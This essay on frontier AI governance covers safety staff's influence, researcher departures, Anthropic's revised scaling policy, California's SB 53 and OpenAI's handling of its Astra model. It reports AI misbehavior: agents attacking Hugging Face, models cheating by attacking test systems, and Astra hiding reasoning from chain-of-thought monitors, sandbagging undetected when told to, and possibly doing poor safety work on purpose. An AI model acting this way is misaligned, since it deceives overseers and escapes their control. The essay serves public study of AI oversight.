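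The staff have gained less power than this might suggest. More than 120 of the 161 studies reported that companies often gave responsible AI (RAI) work lower priority than other AI development. Teams were understaffed, and product schedules left them too little time to test thoroughly. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes a similar problem at one technology organization, where researchers sat in on governance and project meetings during 2023. The researchers had planned to improve the organization's RAI templates and checklists, but found that the bigger obstacle was getting practitioners to engage with these documents at all.

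These studies are only partial evidence about frontier developers, because they cover many kinds of company and mostly concern fairness, privacy and explaining a model's decisions. They also rely heavily on what staff told interviewers, and just two of the 161 included a controlled experiment. Governance staff at a frontier developer may have a formal place in release decisions that the earlier ethics workers lacked, but they also face pressure to launch, probably more than those workers did.

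Deng and colleagues also found a practical answer to redirection in several studies, where staff won money and support by pointing to a law that was in force or that the company expected. Managers can quietly drop a test that the company runs by choice, but they have to find someone to run one that the law requires.

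## The case for putting the main checks outside

The third view of governance jobs is that someone outside the company should be able to insist on the most important checks. People who hold this view think the work inside companies is useful, and some encourage others to do it. But they don't want society to rely on it, because a company controls its staff's jobs, the information they receive and what they may publish. Much of the case comes from people who left frontier developers.

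### Brundage's reasons for leaving

Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, giving several related reasons without saying which mattered most. OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its papers from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on every subject he considered important. He had helped write several versions of the company's publication policy and thought some limits were reasonable, but they had become too much for him. He also lacked time for research he wanted to do, and thought some of it would achieve more if it came from outside the industry.

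Another reason was independence. Brundage had tried to be impartial about OpenAI but was sure that working closely with people there every day had biased him somewhat. He thought outsiders were right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake, and he noticed that people often dismissed a company's warnings about fast progress as hype. Looser publishing rules would not solve this problem, since readers could still discount whatever an employee published.

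Brundage also felt that he had done much of what he set out to do, including telling executives and the board a fair amount about where OpenAI fell short. He thought neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer was ready for AGI, and he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find that controversial. The remaining work was to prepare the rest of the world, partly through regulation of companies like OpenAI, and he expected to do that better from outside. Rosie Campbell, an OpenAI safety researcher, also resigned because she believed she could do more elsewhere, according to TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI*.

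OpenAI broke up Brundage's AGI Readiness team when he left. Its economists went to the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and the other members joined various teams. Brundage arranged to hand some projects to a new Mission Alignment team. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reported that OpenAI had already narrowed Brundage's job over the years while hiring people with political experience to run policy. Meyer speculated that losing the economists finally led Brundage to leave, but Brundage did not mention it. The breakup shows that the company decides whether such a team exists, though the work may have continued, and companies often reorganize a team when its leader leaves.

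Brundage left OpenAI, but he still thought most people who could work there should, and that its safety and security jobs were especially valuable. He thought policy research belongs outside more often than safety and security work does, though he wanted some people inside to push for good policy positions. On this view, the case for working outside the company is stronger for governance research than for technical governance, which needs daily contact with the models.

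### Robinson and the nuclear plant

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. He resigned in 2026 and explained why in "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", an essay published in *The Atlantic* on October 3. The Express Tribune published a Reuters summary of the essay, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). The essay appeared just after news that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, but TechCrunch reported no connection.

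Robinson mainly objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objection that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. His examples included the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Periodic failures may be tolerable when a chatbot gives a bad answer that an engineer can correct the next day, but they are much harder to defend if a single failure could do irreversible harm.

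*Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026) reports that Robinson wanted frontier developers to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with "layers of redundancy" and slow planning, so that one person's mistake would not be enough to cause a disaster. A Chinese retelling of his essay, 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, gives an example from after OpenAI tightened its security in response to the Hugging Face attack. A monitoring system raised an alarm about a model but did not shut it down, and two and a half hours passed before a person stopped the training run. A developer following Robinson's principle would have had a second mechanism to stop the run.

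Backup safeguards help only if they don't all fail for the same reason. If each of two safeguards fails once in a hundred uses, and the failures are unrelated, both will fail once in ten thousand. If one executive in a hurry can overrule both, they may fail together far more often. Two safety teams that report to the same executive have this weakness, however good each team is. This is a reason to put at least one safeguard under someone else's control.

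Robinson also doubted that AI companies had the right expertise. According to 华尔街见闻, he had never knowingly met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe or preventing a reactor from melting down. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote. The relevant experts are not all inside AI companies, because although people there know the most about their models, people in other industries know more about running dangerous systems for decades without a disaster.

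Robinson's essay does not fit the third view perfectly. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he insisted new rules and laws would not be enough because he thought the problem was cultural. 华尔街见闻 read him as concluding that the push for safety could come only from outside the company. Both can be true if outside pressure changes how people inside work, but an inspector who only collects documents would not change the culture.

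An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and said "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". OpenAI also said it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). The reply had some substance, because OpenAI had canceled a model's launch that same week after it failed the company's own safety tests. But canceling a launch does not protect anyone from a model that does damage during testing, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

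Robinson's experience is some evidence against recommending these jobs. He had about as large a part in the company's safety rules and reports as a governance employee could hope for, and he still thought the company took too little care. He did not blame his colleagues, whom he called smart and hard-working. But he is only one person, and someone else in his job might have judged the same launches differently.

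### Benton and the invisible frontier

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR, an independent organization that evaluates how safe AI companies' systems are. Josh Engels left Google DeepMind around the same time to do independent safety research, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026).

In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) focused more on competition than on control over staff, arguing that every frontier company spends too little on safety because falling behind would hurt it too much. Benton wrote that many safety researchers want to do right by the world but feel trapped between handing their jobs to less conscientious people and taking part in enormous harm. Benton thought even holding AI progress at its 2026 pace could be a win, and that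 engineers could build the technical means to do so. But Benton saw a lack of political will and of legal protection for companies, which could face antitrust suits if they agreed to restrain themselves together.

Benton doubted that the political will would appear while nobody outside the companies could see what was happening at the frontier. A company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. Benton therefore wanted companies to disclose how fast their models were improving and how close they were to AI that improves itself. Benton also wanted stricter rules for reporting accidents and near misses, a minimum standard for companies' safety frameworks, and independent assessors to check compliance with those frameworks. Governance staff would still write most of these documents, but someone else would decide whether they were good enough.

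Some information about the pace of development does become public. In November 2026, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* reported a group's finding that Anthropic was developing its AI twice as quickly as the year before, while its chief executive was calling for a slowdown. A legislator deciding whether to support a slowdown would want to know that, but a company has little reason to publicize it.

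### The argument in steps

Put together, the case runs as follows:

1. Competition gives each developer a reason to accept more risk than the public would.
2. A check on a developer is reliable only if it still works when the developer would rather go ahead.
3. The developer decides whether its governance staff keep their jobs, what they see and what they may publish.
4. Their work may therefore fail when it matters most, even if they are able and honest.
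5. An outside body can have its own money, a legal right to information and the freedom to publish.
6. The main check should therefore be outside, with the staff inside supporting it.

Brundage's experience supports the claim about control, and the pressure can also reach board members, who formally rank above management. Meyer recounted that before OpenAI's board briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, Altman had berated Helen Toner, a board member, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticized the company. But a company that can silence or ignore its staff may choose not to. The canceled launch shows that staff, or at least their test results, sometimes change a company's decision.

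The claim about outside bodies is the weakest step in the argument because it describes what they could be like, not what they are like now. OpenAI offered Brundage funding, computing credits and early access to models for his independent work. He had not decided whether to accept, since the offers "may compromise the reality and/or perception of independence". Assessors who need the company's money and permission have many of the same problems as employees. To be more independent, they need another source of funding and a right of access that the company cannot withdraw after a critical report.

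### What outsiders lack

People who favor inside work can reply that an outside check depends on information from the insiders it is meant to replace. Brundage expected to lose some information about the newest systems when he left, but in 2024 he thought this mattered little because the models inside companies were not far ahead of those on sale. That is less true when a company holds models back, as Anthropic began to do in November 2026. Outsiders who can study only public products then fall further behind, even if the company is holding the models back out of caution.

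Independent organizations also need people with experience inside AI companies. METR gains from hiring Benton because Benton knows how a frontier developer works, and Robinson could criticize OpenAI's launches in detail because he had worked on them. This experience goes out of date, so if everyone who worried about catastrophe refused to work at AI companies, outside assessors would soon have fewer people who knew what to ask for.

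Outsiders also tend to arrive late. By the time they test a finished model, people inside have chosen how to train it, which safeguards to build and which dangers to look for. METR investigated OpenAI's agents only after the attack on Hugging Face. An outside inspector might not have noticed the alarm that went unanswered for two and a half hours. Stopping that training run sooner would have required an automatic shutdown, or someone inside with the authority to act at once.

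These points show that outsiders could not do all the checking, but few people propose that. Nuclear power divides the work more sensibly. Operators run the safety systems hour by hour, and a regulator decides whether a plant may run at all. Lawmakers could similarly let outsiders decide whether an AI company may train or release a model. People still disagree about who should make the final decision when the company's staff are satisfied but the outsiders are not. Where the law gives no outsider the power to overrule the company, people inside may be the only ones able to stop a dangerous model, which is a reason to take these jobs even for someone who thinks the main check should be outside.

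### Evidence that would favor each side

Essays by people who left are a biased sample, because employees who win arguments about safety have less reason to resign and may not be free to describe those arguments in public. Readers also question the motives of people who leave. 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) quoted an online demand that anyone who quits an AI company on grounds of conscience should disclose how many shares they own and have sold. Disclosure would help readers judge the writer, but it would not show whether OpenAI takes enough care.

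Cases would be better evidence than testimony. The strongest evidence for outside checks would be a danger that staff had reported and managers had ignored until an outsider exposed it. It would also help the argument if assessors regularly found serious problems that staff had missed, and kept their access after publishing them. Evidence for relying on staff would include costly decisions they brought about, especially if nobody outside was pressing for the same thing. It would also include assessors losing access after criticizing a company, or finding problems only after the harm.

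A more direct test would have staff and outsiders examine the same model separately before release. A third party could then compare what each group found and what the company changed as a result. If the outsiders mostly found what the staff had already written down, the case for outside checks would depend on the outsiders' power to make the company act.

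## Whether written safety frameworks hold

Safety frameworks are the most public product of governance work inside AI companies. Companies date them, and Anthropic archives old versions, so anyone can compare what Anthropic promised with what it did later.

### One threshold in six steps

To write a framework, staff pick a harm, define the level of model ability that would make it much more likely, choose tests, attach safeguards, name the people who decide, and set a rule for changing the document. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, covers all six for existing types of chemical and biological weapons.

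The harm is a potentially catastrophic attack with such a weapon. Until 2026 the threshold also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. GovAI noted that Anthropic removed them without explanation, and suggested that the company might now think they are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

A model crosses the threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon and use it. Anthropic puts no number on "significantly", so its staff have to judge whether a model's help is significant.

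Testing is the hardest step. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required staff to compare what attackers could achieve with the model to what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023, assuming they had funding and up to a year. It also required staff to test models without safety training, because safety training can hide dangerous abilities. The current policy leaves the choice of tests to the company's experts, who must publish their results and reasoning in a Risk Report. By early 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But a model that passes a test about viruses may not be able to help a novice build a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous.

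Anthropic calls the safeguards for this threshold AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. They include classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. Trusted users can get exemptions. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find jailbreaks (ways of getting past the safeguards) and protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft.

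The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. If their case depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too.

Anthropic's board must approve changes to the policy, and the company must publish each new version, with a list of changes, by the day it takes effect. Anthropic can therefore change a threshold without advance public notice or approval from anyone outside its own governance structure.

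### How frameworks spread

Anthropic published its first safety policy on September 19, 2023. OpenAI followed with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on May 17, 2024. By March 2026, GovAI had counted 11 companies that adopted frameworks after Anthropic. Anthropic credits its own policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones "within a few months", though Google DeepMind's came about eight months later.

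The order of publication is consistent with copying, but outsiders were also pushing several companies in the same direction. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky describes developing and pitching the idea with METR in 2023, more than a year before he joined Anthropic full-time. Governments wanted something similar. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google made safety commitments to the White House in July 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Google DeepMind published the first version of its framework days before the Seoul summit and the second days before the Paris summit.

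The documents suggest that both outside pressure and Anthropic's example had an influence. Anthropic's 2025 policy credits METR's idea and proposals from the British, European and American governments. A later version of Google's framework links to British government guidance, METR, Anthropic and OpenAI. Outside pressure probably made each company likely to publish something, while Anthropic's example affected how soon and in what form. Insiders therefore deserve some of the credit for the spread of frameworks, as do people who were not working at a frontier developer at the time.

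The parts of safety frameworks that are easiest to adopt have spread the most. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared 12 companies' policies. All 12 had provisions on accountability and on updating the policy, but only eight gave conditions for halting development. Seven covered capability elicitation, or trying hard enough during tests to bring out everything a model can do. Some practical safeguards have also spread. Anthropic says other companies have adopted classifiers for biological weapons similar to its own.

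### Safeguards that Anthropic built

Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a TIME report that evaluators had found the model might help novices build biological weapons. Anthropic's policy required the safeguards once the company could no longer rule out this danger, so it applied them without having proved that the model was dangerous.

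Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without its Responsible Scaling Policy or something very like it. Engineers had to fit classifiers into the company's products and keep the classifiers fast and cheap. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, and with partners who offered the models on their own platforms. Many of these people had other priorities and their own views about what was dangerous. The policy gave them a shared goal, and the Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with the departments involved. Karnofsky advised on this work, so he has a reason to rate it highly, but he also wrote that he was unsure it was worth the effort.

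Karnofsky was less satisfied with the effect on security. The policy led Anthropic to strengthen its security team and concentrate on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave its systems, which make it harder to steal a model's weights. He worried that the company had neglected duller improvements that would protect it against many kinds of attack.

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic also narrowed the security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders, meaning people with access to the systems that handle the weights. The company argued that weapon-makers were more likely to use a jailbreak than a stolen model, and that few employees could steal one. Karnofsky thought that stopping skilled employees with authorized access would have been unrealistic in the time available. They may be right, but Anthropic lowered the requirement shortly before it first had to meet it,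 later that month.

### The revision of February 2026

Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, changed much more. The table compares the last version before it with the wording in force since July.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main promise | Not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels" | To carry out a list of company plans whatever rivals do, and to promote stricter recommendations for the whole industry |
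| If required safeguards are not ready | Use temporary measures that give equal protection. If that fails, withdraw the model or delete its weights, and pause training of equally capable models where security falls short | Delay the most capable models if Anthropic has a clear lead, or until it matches rivals that all have strong safeguards. In other cases, "strongly consider" a pause |
| Models that help expert teams develop new biological weapons | Anthropic expected to require ASL-4, a stricter standard that it had not yet fully defined | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses. Stronger protection is a recommendation for the industry |
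| Models that can do the work of an entry-level AI researcher | ASL-3 security, and a written argument that the risk from misaligned models is acceptable | No separate threshold |

The last change was awkwardly timed for Anthropic. On February 10, 2026, it hesitantly concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, and two weeks later it removed the threshold. Anthropic did not stop examining the danger, since it had voluntarily published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and its Risk Reports can cover similar ground. But once a model reached that level, Anthropic no longer had to argue that the risk was acceptable.

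Anthropic made the rewrite mainly because it worried that a careful company that paused alone would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research. It also thought that one company might be unable to build some of the stricter safeguards. It cited a study by the research organization RAND, which judged that stopping the most capable state hackers was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but its test results were ambiguous, and the US government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth.

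Karnofsky also thought the old policy gave the company bad incentives. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no way to meet the matching security requirements in that time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the company's models so much that the effect would be similar. Because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would lead to one of these outcomes, staff had a reason to conclude that it had not, and he preferred a policy that let them admit the danger.

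Many people had understood the old policy as a promise. One LessWrong commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees had said the policy bound the company. Another wrote that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom. But he accepted in the essay that the policy had easily given the impression of a commitment to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that Karnofsky had not been at the company when it made the commitments he argued for abandoning. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) quotes Chris Painter, METR's policy director, who thought Anthropic was moving into "triage mode" because safety methods were falling behind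 its models' abilities.

GovAI's researchers disliked the revision at first but came to view it more favorably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also noted that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place. But they thought dropping the commitment made the company more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, since admitting such a risk in a Risk Report would attract less attention than breaking a promise. They suggested undemanding commitments Anthropic could still have made alone, such as minimum spending on safety goals or a board vote before it deployed very capable models.

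This episode partly counts against the argument that managers override safety staff, because Karnofsky himself argued for the change for about a year. He had worked on AI risk for years and joined Anthropic mainly to work on this policy. METR's original proposal in 2023 already allowed a careful developer to continue if others rushed ahead, and Karnofsky says a voluntary pause was never a central goal. Both points weigh against the absorption worry that the company had changed his mind. The clearer failure is that employees led outsiders to think the commitment was stronger than its main designers had intended.

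Anthropic replaced some of the old requirements with a public, nonbinding list of safety goals, which it calls a roadmap. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met one goal in October, almost three months early, by building an automated system to find jailbreaks in its biological weapons classifiers. It had promised to judge success by whether its own findings were more substantial than those of the outsiders it pays. This suggests that a company can meet a goal without binding itself to it, although Anthropic chose the goal and graded the result. In November 2026, nine months after dropping its commitment to pause, Anthropic paused general releases of new models.

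### When a rival relaxes first

Anthropic's policy had always allowed some exceptions in response to rivals, and the company widened them over time. GovAI found that the only such exception in the 2023 version was for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024, Anthropic could consider lowering its required safeguards if another developer had crossed, or was about to cross, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and press the US government to regulate.

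Before the 2026 revision, Anthropic's policy started with strict safeguards, and the company needed evidence that a rival was careless to relax them. For the most capable models, it now starts with weaker safeguards and must strengthen them only if it has strong evidence that rivals are careful or that it has a clear lead. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in, and that uncertainty now favors the looser rule rather than the stricter one.

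Anthropic added one obligation in the other direction. If a rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic must make a serious effort to match it, though it does not have to delay a model while doing so.

OpenAI added its own exception in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk", its highest category, if a rival had already released a similar one. The framework allows this only if OpenAI confirms what the rival has done, announces the change, judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keeps its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions are stricter than the news report suggested, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the critical level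 in cybersecurity.

These exceptions limit how much protection frameworks can provide across an industry. Suppose three companies have equally strong safeguards and one of them releases a model with much weaker ones. Under a clause like OpenAI's, the other two could cut their own safeguards to just above the new minimum, provided they judged that this added little to the overall risk. A company that keeps its strong safeguards when others don't may do little to prevent misuse, since people can switch to a less protected model. But those safeguards still matter if the company's own model might escape its control, because a rival's weaker safeguards don't reduce that danger.

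### Scores for keeping promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) used a detailed scoring guide based on the eight commitments from 2023 to grade companies on what they had disclosed. Fifteen companies signed in 2023, and Apple joined in 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero.

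A zero means the researchers found no qualifying public evidence, not that the company had no security. Companies have good reasons to keep details of their defenses secret. The commitments were also easy to interpret narrowly, because the first round covered only models more powerful than the best then available. The study is therefore better evidence that outsiders could not check most of these promises than that companies broke them.

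The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. Reviewers graded the safety practices of nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using the American scale on which an A is worth 4 points.

| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
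| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

Small differences between these grades mean little. OpenAI got a C+ in the previous edition and missed one by 0.02 points in this one. The gap between the top three companies and the rest is more informative. So is the fact that no company scored above a D+ for existential safety, the category that covers whether companies are prepared for catastrophe.

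The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). GovAI warned in March that other companies might use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The index is not evidence that this happened, because OpenAI introduced its exception for rivals ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. The companies could have retreated independently under the same commercial pressure, just as pressure from governments may have led them all to publish frameworks.

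Not every revision in 2026 weakened a framework. Google DeepMind updated its framework in April, and frontierrisk judged the new version better overall, partly because it raised a security standard.

### When the law requires a framework

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, and the law protects some employees who report dangers. In Europe, companies can follow a code of practice to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Those that sign it must write a framework, give it to the European Commission's AI Office and, in some cases, publish a summary.

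Without these rules, a company that ignored its own framework mainly risked embarrassment. Under SB 53 it can face a penalty, and it cannot legally stop publishing a framework, even if a new chief executive dislikes it. GovAI noted that the law also requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, which officials could compare with the company's promises.

But SB 53 lets each company write its own thresholds. A developer can weaken one if it publishes the change and gives a reason, as Anthropic did voluntarily in February 2026. A million-dollar penalty is also small for a company that earns billions. The law mainly prevents companies from weakening their commitments quietly, and it helps most where customers, employees or legislators would object to an open change. Europe's rules have not guaranteed good frameworks either, as the Future of Life Institute observed when it ranked Mistral, the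 leading European developer, last.

The legal duty has also led companies to separate the commitments they make to comply with the law from their more ambitious ones. Anthropic addresses legal requirements in a Frontier Compliance Framework and keeps the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May for the same purpose, while its Preparedness Framework includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". This separation lets staff try stricter rules without making each one a legal obligation, but it also makes those rules harder to enforce. Governance staff who want a safeguard to remain after they leave therefore have reason to argue for including it in the legal document, which the company's lawyers have reason to oppose.

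## Whether governance staff can stop or delay a model

The best-documented case of a safety framework slowing a model down is OpenAI's handling of Astra in August and September 2026. OpenAI published five accounts of its decisions within a month, so outsiders can follow most of the process from the first worrying test result to the release.

### The August pauses

On August 6, after a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cybersecurity ability in Astra. Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI had placed its earlier models no higher than the level below.

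OpenAI announced the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including during training. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said he was proud "that we are erring on the side of caution" (Constantin, *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, 2026).

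OpenAI took another 25 days to decide that Astra had crossed the threshold. If it had waited until then to add any protections, its staff would have kept using a very capable hacking model under looser controls for most of August. Deciding how much proof to wait for is typical governance work, and here OpenAI added some of the protections when it knew only that Astra might have crossed the threshold.

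But OpenAI was already slowing down because its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, the company first stopped running frontier models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then let the work resume case by case. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and restarted it on August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

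Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued. Even so, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI had never before paused any part of AI development over safety.

OpenAI's account partly separates the effects of the attack from those of the threshold. Its expanded monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tool use by models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous leading model. Once OpenAI suspected that Astra was Critical, it extended this monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, including everyday work by its own staff. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the release had slipped by some weeks, first because of the pause after the attack and then because of extra safety work. The framework therefore seems to have lengthened a delay that the attack had started.

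### Permission to stop a run

The August changes also gave some employees more power over training. OpenAI's monitors are supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

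This rule favors caution more than the process for approving a release does. Safety staff who want to block a release have to persuade executives that the model is too dangerous, whereas during a serious alert, staff who want to continue the run must show that nothing is wrong, and doubt is enough to stop it. The rule still depends on a person responding to the alert and acting, and the two-and-a-half-hour wait that David Robinson described would have broken it badly.

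OpenAI also now requires a new Astra model to pass an alignment evaluation and go through a period of restricted use before employees can generally use it as a coding agent, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). These checks matter because a dangerous agent can do harm before customers have access to it.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the models being watched, though the figure varies a lot between tasks. The company also reported that it required substantial engineering work and delayed research. This is evidence that safety work affected decisions, since a company that only wanted to look careful could have chosen a less demanding measure.

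### From "cannot rule out" to release

Most of the evidence that Astra was Critical came from OpenAI's own experts. They gave the model the source code of a widely used browser and told it to find and exploit unknown flaws. The experts watched for safety problems but could not guide the research. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack, but the experts found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the public release's protections. Astra adapted the attack to the public release in another 12 hours. In a separate test, it took less than 12 hours to go from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

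The automated tests were harder to interpret. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from 41 known flaws in a browser component, but some of the answers may have been in its training data. In one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, and instead recalled and used a different one from the following year. OpenAI's staff built a new test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws during the test.

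An outside security company, Irregular, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 tasks involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest tasks. A company that wanted to keep Astra at the lower level could have cited these results to justify doing so.

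OpenAI did the opposite on September 1, when it declared the threshold met. This counts in its favor, since Holden Karnofsky has warned that staff will avoid declaring a threshold crossed if doing so would halt development. But the declaration was much less disruptive than a halt, because OpenAI announced in the same document that its safeguards were already good enough for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

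By then almost four weeks had passed since the first warning, and OpenAI had attached conditions. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, with wider access for defenders to follow. OpenAI trained the model to refuse more requests for help with hacking. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to get around its restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When customers used Astra with tools, OpenAI also began monitoring for signs that the model was acting without permission, and the monitoring system could stop a task automatically.

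OpenAI's staff described the safeguards in an internal report. The Safety Advisory Group used the report to make a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership then decided the safeguards were sufficient. The public system card summarizes the report, but readers cannot tell from the summary whether anyone in the group wanted a longer delay.

### Launches that worried the staff

Some people who worked on Astra's safety were alarmed by what they found. OpenAI relies heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before acting, to catch bad behavior. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor this way than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could control its written reasoning better and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to underperform on a test without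 being caught, it succeeded.

The newsletter Transformer reported that two OpenAI researchers had publicly expressed concerns. Tomek Korbak was "deeply worried" about the decline in monitorability and said that monitorability had no good substitute. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring, was "very worried" that Astra was deliberately doing poor work on safety tasks it disliked. OpenAI released the model anyway. Neither researcher is known to have formally opposed the launch, so this is weaker evidence that staff cannot stop a model than an overruled objection would be.

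OpenAI argued that Astra being harder to monitor mattered less because it behaved better. In one test, OpenAI gave models very difficult hacking tasks and left them a way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems, as its agents had done in July. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of trials and Astra in none. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra set off about half as many alerts for serious misbehavior.

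Astra could tell when someone was testing it, which makes these results less reassuring. Apollo Research, an outside assessor that tested the model before release, said that because of this awareness, low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence either way. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who helped investigate the July attack, suspected that OpenAI had trained away specific behaviors without removing their cause. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to explain how the cheating test related to Astra's training and to emphasize that an absence of failures does not prove reliability. It would have been better to explain this before the launch.

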